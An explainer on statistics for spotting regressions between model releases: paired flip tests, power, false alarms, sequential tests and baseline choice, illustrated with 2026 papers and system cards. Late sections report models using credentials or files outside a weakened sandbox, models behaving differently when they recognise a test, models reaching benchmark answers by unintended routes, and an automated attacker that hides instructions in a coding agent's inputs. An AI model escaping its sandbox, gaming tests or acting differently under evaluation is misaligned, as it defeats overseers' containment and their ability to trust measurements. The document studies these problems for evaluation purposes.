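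Even the three successes are doubtful, because the Llama figures are inconsistent. Churn of 21.3% is 426 of the 2,000 items, but 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations add up to 591. Cacioli also reports that 56.4% of the 952 items left after exclusions changed by at least 0.2, which is in practice the same criterion and gives 537. The 21.3% is made up of 11.0% improved and 10.3% deteriorated, or about 220 and 206 items, both below the limit of 229. On those figures, only one of the four counts would pass the check. The Qwen churn rate and item counts are consistent, at 560.

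The check also seems able to show only that improvements outnumber deteriorations, or the reverse, not that there are more of either than chance would produce. If it swaps the two versions' labels on an item's whole set of answers, an improvement becomes a deterioration of the same size, and the total number of changed items stays the same. Shuffling 426 changed items this way would give a limit of about 230, and shuffling 560 would give about 299, both close to the paper's limits.

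The 42% figure has the same weaknesses. It uses the smaller Llama count, and some of the 179 "missed" items probably had not changed. Comparing single answers does miss real changes, as the example of a failure rate rising from 10% to 50% shows, but this study doesn't establish how many.

Its broader finding, that updates move many items in both directions, is much better supported. Among the 560 changed Qwen items, the median change was 0.9, for example from 0 correct answers to 9, which would almost never happen by chance. Among the 426 changed Llama items, the median was 0.5. If none of the 952 Llama items had really changed, at most about 40 would have moved that far by chance, but more than 200 did.

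Fisher's test on each item avoids the shared threshold, though with ten answers it can detect only large changes. Cacioli suggests another option, a beta-binomial or hierarchical model, which allows some items to vary more than others and uses the whole suite to improve each item's estimate. UK AISI's HiBayES is a framework for fitting such models. On the agent tasks in the GAIA benchmark, a beta-binomial model fitted the results better than the corresponding binomial model.

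## When do the flips show that the model has become worse overall?

Rerunning an item can show whether the model now fails it more often, but a release decision usually depends on the model's performance over all the tasks that the suite represents. In the invented suite, 14 items went from pass to fail and 12 went from fail to pass. McNemar's test (1947) gives the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large.

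### A coin toss for every flip

The 974 items with the same result in both runs affect both scores equally, so the drop of 0.2 points comes entirely from the 26 flips. Suppose that the two models are equally accurate over all the tasks the suite represents. A flip must then be as likely to be positive as negative, because otherwise one model would be more accurate than the other. The number of negative flips among the 26 behaves like the number of heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the chance of 14 or more heads:

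$$p = \sum_{k=14}^{26} \binom{26}{k} \frac{1}{2^{26}} \approx 0.42$$

Two equally good models would produce a result at least this bad 42% of the time. To get below the usual 5% limit, 18 of the 26 flips would have to be negative (p = 0.038), a drop of 1.0 point. Seventeen would not be enough (p = 0.084).

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this version of the test for checking whether a change has damaged a model. The test is one-sided, so it counts only results that favour the old model, and it uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead of the approximation in McNemar's original formula. The approximation can matter in close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. In two-sided tests, the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the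 exact one was 0.054.

The test only compares the number of negative flips with the number of positive flips, so a high p-value doesn't show that the 14 negative flips happened by chance. If an update really broke 14 items and repaired 12 others, p would still be 0.42.

### Two scores on the same questions

Many people would compare the scores differently, by calculating a margin of error for each and combining them. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.75 and 0.76 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

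$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{1000} + \frac{0.938 \times 0.062}{1000}} \approx 1.07 \text{ points}$$

That calculation treats the models as if each had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions, so that one of them might have had an easier set. Both models answered the same questions, so this kind of luck cancels out. The correct standard error depends on the flip rate, *f*, and the number of items, *N*:

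$$\sqrt{\frac{f - \text{drop}^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.026 - 0.002^2}{1000}} \approx 0.51 \text{ points}$$

Treating the two runs' scores as independent doubles the uncertainty, so a team that does this will dismiss some real declines as chance. A true drop of 1.5 points would typically measure about 2.9 standard errors by the correct, paired method but only 1.4 by the independent one. Across 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an independent comparison would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

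*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of hidden biases in language models, seems to contain an example of this problem. It reports 52 biases found with McNemar's test, but its 95% confidence intervals for 17 of them include zero. It calculates the intervals with a method designed for independent groups, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### Small drops in compressed models

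Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested models after changes meant to make them cheaper to run. Most were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. They left out the maths benchmark for the 70B model because of a parsing problem, so that model was tested on 20,282 items. The table shows some of their results.

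| Model and change | Flips | Negative / positive | Change in score | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B, same command run again** | 1.3% | 163 / 168 | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| **8B, different chips** | 2.7% | 327 / 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| **8B, 8-bit version (FP8)** | 8.7% | 1,095 / 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| **8B, 8-bit cache and attention** | 9.0% | 1,241 / 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| **8B, 4-bit weights** | 12.6% | 1,816 / 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
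| **70B, 8-bit cache and attention** | 4.2% | 453 / 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

In four comparisons on the 8B model, the researchers repeated the same command, switched the serving software, used one chip instead of eight, or moved to different chips. Nothing meaningful had changed, but between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items flipped. The invented suite's 26 flips (2.6%) fall within this range, so they don't by themselves suggest that the update had any effect.

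That range may not apply to every suite. When the researchers repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on the maths benchmark, and four of the six benchmarks had none. The maths problems probably need longer answers, which give small numerical differences more chances to change the text. A team can check what is normal for its own suite by running the baseline model twice.

The third and fourth rows of the table have nearly the same flip rate, but only the fourth shows a decline. Earlier researchers treated a flip rate of 5% or a drop of more than 2 points as a warning sign. The first rule would flag the harmless 8-bit version in the third row, and both would miss the 0.29-point drop in the last row.

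The evidence is very strong for the 0.79-point drop but not for the 0.29-point drop. Kübler and colleagues tested 13 quantized or pruned versions on this suite. Even if all 13 had been as good as the originals, there would have been about a 28% chance of at least one p-value of 0.025 or lower. The 0.29-point result is therefore too weak to support their claim that their tests can confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation.

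The largest drop on this suite was 39.5 points, for a 4-bit version of the 70B model. The same version lost far less when the researchers spot-checked it with different serving software, so they suspect a bug in the first software. A significant result shows that there is a problem somewhere in the system under test, but not necessarily in the model.

### One verdict from several benchmarks

The six benchmarks range from 541 to 12,032 items, and a change can damage one without affecting the others. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results:

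- The pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large suite.
- The largest-drop test finds the benchmark with the most lopsided flips for its size. It then simulates fair coin tosses on all the benchmarks to see how often the most lopsided one would look at least as bad.
- Fisher's method runs McNemar's test on each of the *T* benchmarks and combines the p-values into one number, $-2\sum \ln p_i$. If nothing has got worse, this number follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2*T* degrees of freedom).

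The choice of test made a large difference for another version of the 8B model, with 8-bit weights. It had 577 negative and 549 positive flips overall, giving a pooled p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, the benchmark of difficult science questions, 17 of its 21 flips were negative. The largest-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013, but those 21 flips had little effect on the pooled test, which counted all 1,126.

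In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was best at finding damage spread evenly over all of them, and the largest-drop test was best when only one was affected. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases. Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. The simulated rate was lower because the three tests use the same flips and often agree. A team that wants to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5% can raise an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 1.7%. The GPQA result would still raise an alarm at that threshold, but the 70B model's 0.29-point drop would not.

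All three methods can mislead if repeated runs of an item are counted as separate items. Suppose a team runs the invented suite 100 times at temperature zero and gets identical answers each time. Counting every repeat separately would give 1,400 negative flips out of 2,600 and a p-value of about 0.00005, although the repeats add no new information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each item's repeats for each model and take the difference between the two averages. They then randomly reverse the signs of these differences many times and count how often the result shows a drop at least as large as the real one.

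### How small a drop can a suite detect?

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size. If the models are equally good, the measured drop has a standard error of about $\sqrt{f/N}$. A one-sided test at 5% flags any drop larger than 1.645 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true drop has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that line:

$$\text{smallest detectable drop} \approx (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}} = 2.49\sqrt{\frac{0.026}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

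In the invented suite, a drop of 1.3 points means 13 more negative flips than positive ones. The suite could easily miss a decline of half a point. This table applies the formula to other suites:

| Items | 2.6% of items flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| **1,000** | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **5,000** | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| **25,000** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

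Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items. The flip rate matters as much as the number of items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats a 3.0-point gain as stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of items, because the 3.0-point gain involved far fewer flips.

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) recommends calculating the detectable difference before a test, using a cautious guess for the flip rate. The paper's small study shows why a team should also save the result for each item. Zhuang, Li and Fan compared four models with their quantized versions on 500 items from each of four benchmarks, and the largest change was 3.2 points. Their two-sided version of the formula gives a detectable difference of 4.0 points if 10% of items flip and 2.8 points if 5% do. They hadn't kept the item results, so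 they couldn't tell which figure applied.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items that are unlikely to flip, since only flips carry information about the balance. They ran the original 8B model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Removing the questions whose result never varied cut the set almost in half and kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and attention. This saves money if a team only wants to know whether overall accuracy has fallen. It is a poor choice for a team that also wants to find new failures, because the missing 11% includes any items that the old model passed all ten times and the changed model failed. Those are the negative flips least likely to be due to chance.

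The formula also assumes that the flips are independent. If eight of the 14 negative flips came from one revoked credential, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Kotawala measured a milder form of this dependence on MMLU-Pro, where a model that is better at one law question tends to be better at others. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart, the usual calculation gave a requirement of 432 questions. Accounting for the 14 subject areas raised it to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Fourteen groups are too few to estimate the correction precisely, but it was far too large to ignore.

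### Showing that a model has not got worse

A p-value of 0.42 means that the test found no clear evidence of a decline, but it doesn't rule one out. A small enough suite would give a high p-value even after a serious decline. To show that the candidate model is acceptable, a team needs a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the model has got worse by at least some margin and checks whether the results let the team reject that assumption.

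The team first chooses the largest worsening it would accept, say 1 point. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the drop:

$$0.2 \pm 1.96 \times 0.51 = -0.8 \text{ to } 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The candidate could be anywhere from 0.8 points better to 1.2 points worse. Since this range includes drops of more than 1 point, the candidate fails the non-inferiority test, even though McNemar's test found no significant drop. If the two models were equally good and 2.6% of items still flipped, the team would need about 2,000 items to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point drop.

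With a margin of 1.5 points, the same results would pass. The team therefore has to set the margin before seeing the results, or it can always find one that lets the release go ahead. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compared a small coding model with a larger, more heavily compressed one on 542 tasks. The small model solved 48 tasks that the large one failed, and the large one solved 45 that the small one failed (two-sided p = 0.84). The 90% interval ran from 2.4 points worse for the small model to 3.5 points better. With a 3-point margin, the small model therefore counted as no worse, but the two were not shown to be equivalent, because the small model might be more than 3 points better. The small model would have failed with a 2-point margin, and Patodiya discloses having chosen the 3-point margin after seeing the data.

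### NVIDIA's four verdicts

NVIDIA's comparison command, `nel compare`, combines McNemar's test with a tolerance for the size of the drop. It returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| **PASS** | No evidence of a meaningful regression | Proceed |
| **WARN** | A significant change, but smaller than the tolerance | Inspect the flips and decide whether they matter |
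| **BLOCK** | A significant regression larger than the tolerance | Fix or reject the candidate |
| **INCONCLUSIVE** | Too little data to detect a regression of the size that matters | Run more items |

The fourth verdict is the most valuable addition, because with a significance test alone, a small, uninformative run would look like good news. By these definitions, the invented suite should get a PASS at the default tolerance of 5 points, since it can detect much smaller drops, but should get an INCONCLUSIVE if the team sets the tolerance to 1 point. None of the verdicts reflects how severe the new failures are.

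The default tolerance is too loose for a regression suite. If the invented suite's score fell by 4.9 points, its failures would rise from 60 to 109, but the verdict would be only WARN. NVIDIA itself suggests a tolerance of 1 point for changes such as quantization. A strict mode returns code 0 for PASS, 1 for BLOCK and 2 for both WARN and INCONCLUSIVE. An automated pipeline that stops only on code 1 will therefore let an inconclusive candidate through.

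NVIDIA's documentation also has a table of detectable effects that appears to be mislabelled. It lists 8.8% for 100 flips and 2.8% for 1,000. The two-sided formula gives almost exactly these figures if 100 and 1,000 are the total numbers of items and 10% of them flip. With 100 flips among 1,000 items, the detectable drop is 2.8 points, not 8.8. The documentation then applies the table to a coding test with 164 items and about 16 flips, and gives the detectable regression as about 22%. But 16 flips can't lower the score on 164 items by more than 9.8 points, and the formula gives a detectable drop of about 7 points. If the command uses the mislabelled numbers to decide which results are inconclusive, it will prompt teams to collect more data than they need.

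The treatment of repeats is also unclear. The tutorial describes pairing each repeat separately, and NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* describes averaging each problem's repeats before the analysis. Averaging is correct, for the reason Kübler and colleagues give, so a team that uses repeats should check which method its version applies.

### Fifty-two tests a year

A 5% limit allows one false alarm in 20 tests. If a team runs the comparison every week and the model never changes, it should expect

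$$52 \times 0.05 = 2.6 \text{ false alarms a year}$$

and, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%. The exact test does slightly better with few flips. With 26 flips, the nearest it can get to 5% without exceeding it is 3.8%, or about two false alarms a year.

Checking for changes more often produces more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common way of monitoring a model judge. The judge repeatedly rescored items from a set of 200 that people had already graded, and after every new score, a standard test at the 5% level checked whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades had changed. Although nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the simulated streams for one dataset and 67% for another.

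With the Bonferroni correction, the limit for each of the 52 tests would be about 0.1%. In the invented suite, at least 22 of the 26 flips, rather than 18, would then have to be negative, and the smallest drop the team could reliably detect would rise from 1.3 to 2.0 points. The team would have almost no false alarms but would miss more real declines.

A fixed cutoff that ignores sample size doesn't work either, because it can raise too many false alarms on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran 30 days of daily checks on census data that never changed. One popular detector, whose standard cutoff doesn't depend on sample size, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 rows and on an average of 1.6 days when each had 200. A team that investigates every 2-point drop will have the same problem with its smaller suites.

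### Limiting the share of false alerts

Many teams can accept a few false alarms if most alerts are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alerts that are false. Researchers usually control it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a looser limit than the one before.

Suppose a team tests five slices for a decline and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.60. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01 for every slice, so the team would report only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for a false discovery rate of 5% are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. With this method, the team would report every slice up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit, which here means the first four. If the team used this method routinely with independent tests, the share of false alarms among the slices in each report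 would average at most 5%.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the procedure to decide which behaviour changes to report after a model is modified. A language model reads pairs of answers from the old and new versions and proposes a difference for each group of prompts. A second model then scores new answers without being told which version wrote them, and the researchers test whether the proposed difference helps tell the versions apart. On one set of 135 proposed differences, an average of 108 passed for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, but only 41 passed for a model with edited facts, so a report of all 135 for the edited model would have been mostly noise.

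The standard procedure needs all the p-values at once, but a weekly monitor has to decide whether to raise an alert before next week's result exists. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) adapts an online version for experiments in which researchers keep adding treatments without knowing how many there will be. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proves that when monitoring has no end date, even online methods can't guarantee a false discovery rate at every possible stopping time if the average wait for a false alarm is finite. Someone could wait for the first false alarm and stop there, and every alarm reported would be false. The paper proposes dividing the error by the expected length of monitoring instead, which is close to setting a limit on false alarms per year.

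### Tests that allow repeated looks

Sequential tests let a team look at the results as often as it likes without raising the false alarm rate. Many recent ones work like a series of bets. For example, the team could start with an imaginary $1 and bet 30% of the current total on each flip being negative. A negative flip multiplies the total by 1.3 and a positive one by 0.7. If the two models are equally good, each bet is fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The team can therefore raise an alarm when the total reaches $20 and keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

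In the invented suite, 14 wins and 12 losses leave

$$1.3^{14} \times 0.7^{12} \approx \$0.54$$

An alarm would require 20 negative flips out of 26 rather than 18, because the test lets the team check the results at any time. Its guarantee also requires each new bet to use new evidence, so it would not hold for a team that keeps comparing the same items with the same baseline run.

Li used a test of this kind on the judge's scores and got false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams, compared with 75% and 67% for the standard test. The method also detected a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 streams of one dataset and 50 of 60 in the other, typically after about 500 items. With 50 human-graded items, rescored less often, it caught the same change 7% of the time. Because the graded items never change, a worse product can't affect their scores, so an alarm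 on them points to the judge. A team that watches only its overall score can't tell whether the product or the judge has changed.

Sequential tests need more data than a single planned test. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a test that remains valid whenever the team stops needed 2.15 times as many questions. It couldn't distinguish one pair of models even though their ordinary p-value was 0.00006. A team that knows in advance how many times it will check the results can reduce the extra data needed by planning those checks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* combines McNemar's test with O'Brien–Fleming spending, which sets a very strict significance threshold for the early checks and leaves most of the 5% false-positive allowance for the last.

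A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still miss real problems. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases changes based on evaluation scores and later checks some of them against real outcomes. In one simulation, a sequential monitor that could trigger a return to the old process gave a false alarm in 2.5% of runs, within its limit of 5%. In another, where the link between scores and outcomes broke down, a monitor based on the company's live experiments detected this in only 1.7% of runs.

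## Which earlier run should be the baseline?

After a few releases, a team has several earlier runs to compare a new one with. The obvious choice is the previous release, which gives the team a rolling baseline that moves forward each time it accepts a release. It could instead keep one early release as a fixed baseline, use the best score so far, or set an absolute limit that doesn't refer to any earlier run. These choices answer different questions:

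| Baseline | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous release** | What did this update change? | Small losses that add up over many releases |
| **Fixed early release** | How far has the product moved since then? | A recent loss that is smaller than the gains before it |
| **Best score so far** | Has the product lost something it once had? | How much of the best score was luck |
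| **Absolute limit** | Is the product good enough, or safe enough? | Any change that doesn't cross the limit |

### Eight small drops

Suppose the score on the invented suite starts at 94.0% and drops 0.8 points with each of the next eight releases. The team's gate blocks any release that scores more than 1 point below the baseline. Losses of more than 1 point are in bold.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
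|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass rate (%)** | 93.2 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| **Loss since the previous release** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Loss since the first run** | 0.8 | **1.6** | **2.4** | **3.2** | **4.0** | **4.8** | **5.6** | **6.4** |

With a rolling baseline, the gate never blocks a release, even though the suite's score falls by 6.4 points and its failures rise from 60 to 124. A fixed baseline triggers an alert at the second release.

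Adding a significance test to the rolling baseline wouldn't help. If each update flips 26 items, a loss of 0.8 points means 17 negative flips and 9 positive ones, which is one negative flip short of significance. Compared with the first run, the second release would have up to 34 negative flips and 18 positive ones, giving a p-value of about 0.02.

A fixed baseline is much less useful for deciding which failures to read. By the eighth release, at least 64 items that passed in the first run would be failing, and the latest update would have broken no more than 17 of them. Reviewers would see the rest again with every release. It therefore makes sense to list new failures relative to the previous release and compare scores with a fixed baseline.

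Fixed baselines also go out of date. If a suite's score climbs from 70% to 94% over several releases and then drops to 88%, a comparison with the first release shows a gain of 18 points. Comparing with the best score so far would show the 6-point loss.

The best earlier score was probably a lucky one. If eight equally good releases differ only by chance, with about 26 flips between any two runs, the best of their scores will be about half a point too high on average. That uses up half of the 1-point tolerance before any real decline. The team can correct this by running the best release again and using the new score. Keeping the best result for each item would be worse, because an item that a model passes half the time will almost certainly pass at least once in eight runs and then look broken in half of later runs.

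### Limits that refer to no earlier run

With a limit of 90%, the team in the example would get its first alert at the sixth release, which is late for detecting drift. But a limit can show whether a candidate is safe enough, which a comparison with an earlier run can't. If the first release was already unsafe, a candidate that only matches it is unsafe too.

Anthropic uses limits of this kind for dangerous capabilities, where a higher score is worse. It publishes a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology test with images, the limit is the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Its successor could score 50% lower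 or 50% higher and still be above the limit, so only a comparison with earlier models can show the change.

Developers can also change a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for two risks, automated AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A model may fall below a threshold in one report and above it in another without having changed, so a team should record which version of the threshold it applied.

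A score close to the limit also raises the question of who has to prove what. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that doubles the pace of its own AI progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the November 2026 models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that these numbers can't rule out a doubling. Non-inferiority tests rest on the same reasoning. The day after the release, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. On biology, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't say what higher score would have changed its decision. Without that information, readers can't tell how close a model came.

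### Safer than which predecessor?

Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with several earlier models, usually with a margin of error. This table lists four of them in order of release, from June to September 2026. The first two rows give the share of harmful single-message requests that the model answered without helping to cause the harm. The last two give the share of longer conversations about child safety in which it behaved appropriately throughout.

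| | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests, no system prompt** | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 96.67% ± 0.15 | 96.34% ± 0.16 | 94.67% ± 0.73 |
| **Harmful requests, on claude.ai** | 99.54% ± 0.07 | 99.20% ± 0.07 | 98.54% ± 0.14 | 99.53% ± 0.08 |
| **Child safety, no system prompt** | 88% ± 5 | 88% ± 3 | 86% ± 4 | 84% ± 6 |
| **Child safety, on claude.ai** | 98% ± 2 | 96% ± 2 | 99% ± 2 | 100% |

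The first row resembles the drift example. A gate with a 1-point tolerance and a rolling baseline would have passed Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and blocked Fable 5.1. In its text, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the latest release, Opus 5, and reports a gap of almost two points. The gap with Fable 5, the earlier model of the same class, is 2.3 points, and the share of harmful answers rises from 3.1% to 5.3%. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the two Fable models are level. Anthropic traces most of the gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. It also says its grading was deliberately strict.

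The child safety scores without a system prompt fall by 4 points over the four models, and Anthropic describes the latest score as within the margin of error. Each step and the whole fall are within that margin, which is about 8 points for a difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the fall may be due to chance alone. But a test this small could easily miss a real loss of 4 points, and a team that accepts "within the margin of error" at every release could miss several such losses in a row.

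Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on which predecessor it is compared with. In Anthropic's automated audit of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more misaligned than Opus 5 but less misaligned than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports in an earlier card that Mythos 5 scored between two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of resistance to attacks during coding and computer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 avoids some of this ambiguity by reporting both the level of alignment risk, which is very low, and the change, which is an increase over earlier Sonnet models.

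Some of the comparisons have no margins of error. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from other files and systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference from Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios and could easily be chance, but the difference from Mythos 5.1 is too large to be chance.

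Even so, the large drop may not mean that Mythos 5.2 would behave that much better outside a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In these transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Anthropic says little about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it makes models behave better, a newer model could look safer than its predecessor partly because it is better at recognising tests. Choosing a different baseline wouldn't remove this problem.

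Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns against reading too much into these comparisons. It explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The claim is therefore only as reliable as those evals. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes an example from the post, in which a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would not support someone in a crisis. If that model replaced a more helpful one, the comparison would show an improvement. Anthropic recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty, document their test settings and check AI graders against human experts.

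The usual scores also leave out how serious a failure is. According to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates and ignore severity. Halving a score for toxic language, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm. A successor with fewer but worse failures would look safer on most safety benchmarks.

### When the tests change

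A fixed baseline is useful only while the team can still run comparable tests. Suppose the earlier release scored 94% on the old suite and the candidate scores 88% on a harder new one. To find out how much of the 6-point drop comes from the new suite, the team has to run the earlier release on it. If the earlier release scores 89%, the candidate is 1 point worse and the harder suite accounts for the other 5.

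Anthropic does this for many of its tests and notes that earlier models' scores differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Readers should therefore compare models within one card and not take the old score from an old card. The virology test with images shows why. Anthropic updated the test so that newer models could use their thinking settings, and it gives scores for both versions:

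| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| **Opus 5** | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| **Mythos 5.1** | – | 0.58 |

On the new version, Mythos 5.1 is slightly below Mythos 5 and slightly above Opus 5. Comparing its new score with the other two models' old scores would wrongly put it above Mythos 5 and below Opus 5. Anthropic considers the differences between versions too small to matter, so neither ranking supports any conclusions.

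A stronger test can change the results far more. The security company Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which hides instructions in the material that a coding agent reads. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results from both the existing attacker and one that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with thinking switched on and without extra safeguards against such attacks:

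| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 5** | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| **Opus 5** | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| **Fable 5.1** | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| **Fable 5** | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Fable 5 with the old attacker and slightly easier with the new one. Anthropic will use the new attacker as its main coding test. Because Anthropic ran four models against both attackers, readers can see that the jump from 9.3% to 56.9% came from a better attacker, not a worse model.

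Once a model has been retired, a team can still score its saved responses with a new judge, but it can't get answers to new questions or reliably estimate what the model would have scored on them. In the same table, the attack success rate rose about sixfold for Fable 5.1 and 34-fold for Opus 5, so there is no single conversion factor. Estimating from the old gap between two models doesn't solve the problem either. Fable 5 had been 7 points easier to attack than Opus 5. If Fable 5 were no longer available, adding that gap to Opus 5's new result would give an expected success rate of nearly 98% with the new attacker, but the real figure is 87%. A team should therefore run its fixed baseline on every new suite as soon as the suite is ready, and choose a new fixed baseline before the old one becomes unavailable.

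A model's name is also not enough to identify a baseline. When Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test with the old attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 mostly compared Opus 4.8 with itself. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

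Developers sometimes have to correct a baseline score after publishing it. When Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating on BrowseComp, a web research test, it found nine more solutions by Sonnet 4.6 that had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model now counts all nine as wrong, which lowers its score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For Opus 4.6, used as a team of agents, Anthropic reran the 11 affected problems with the leaks removed. The model solved 8 of them properly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.2. Marking affected solutions as wrong requires no new runs, but a later model will look better against the resulting baseline than against one corrected by a rerun.

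To follow progress over a longer period, Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, with Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, fixed at 130. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so the models don't all need results on the same benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Opus 5 scored 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1). Each update recalculates the whole scale, so earlier values shift slightly. In September, Anthropic concluded that the leap with Mythos Preview in April was a one-time event. In November, with Mythos 5.2 included, it found that a lasting change in the rate of progress fitted the scores better, according to Mowshowitz. Comparing each model only with the one before it would not have revealed that change.

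### Who should accept a new baseline?

The simplest rule for a rolling baseline is to let every run that passes the gate become the next baseline. Under that rule, the invented suite's 14 negative flips would turn into known failures without anybody having decided that they were acceptable. Somebody should make that decision, preferably not the person who made the change or who is responsible for the release date. The record of the decision should include:

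- the run's full log, including its settings and every response
- every new failure that the team accepts, with the reason and the name of whoever will deal with it
- the change since the fixed baseline as well as since the previous release
- the tolerance, and the date on which the team set it

Two incidents in the Fable 5.1 card show why the first item matters. In one, Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier results for Claude 5 models were wrongly labeled "without thinking". The runs had used thinking because the default setting had changed and the test software didn't set it explicitly. A record of the intended settings would not have revealed the error, so a team needs to save the settings the run actually used.

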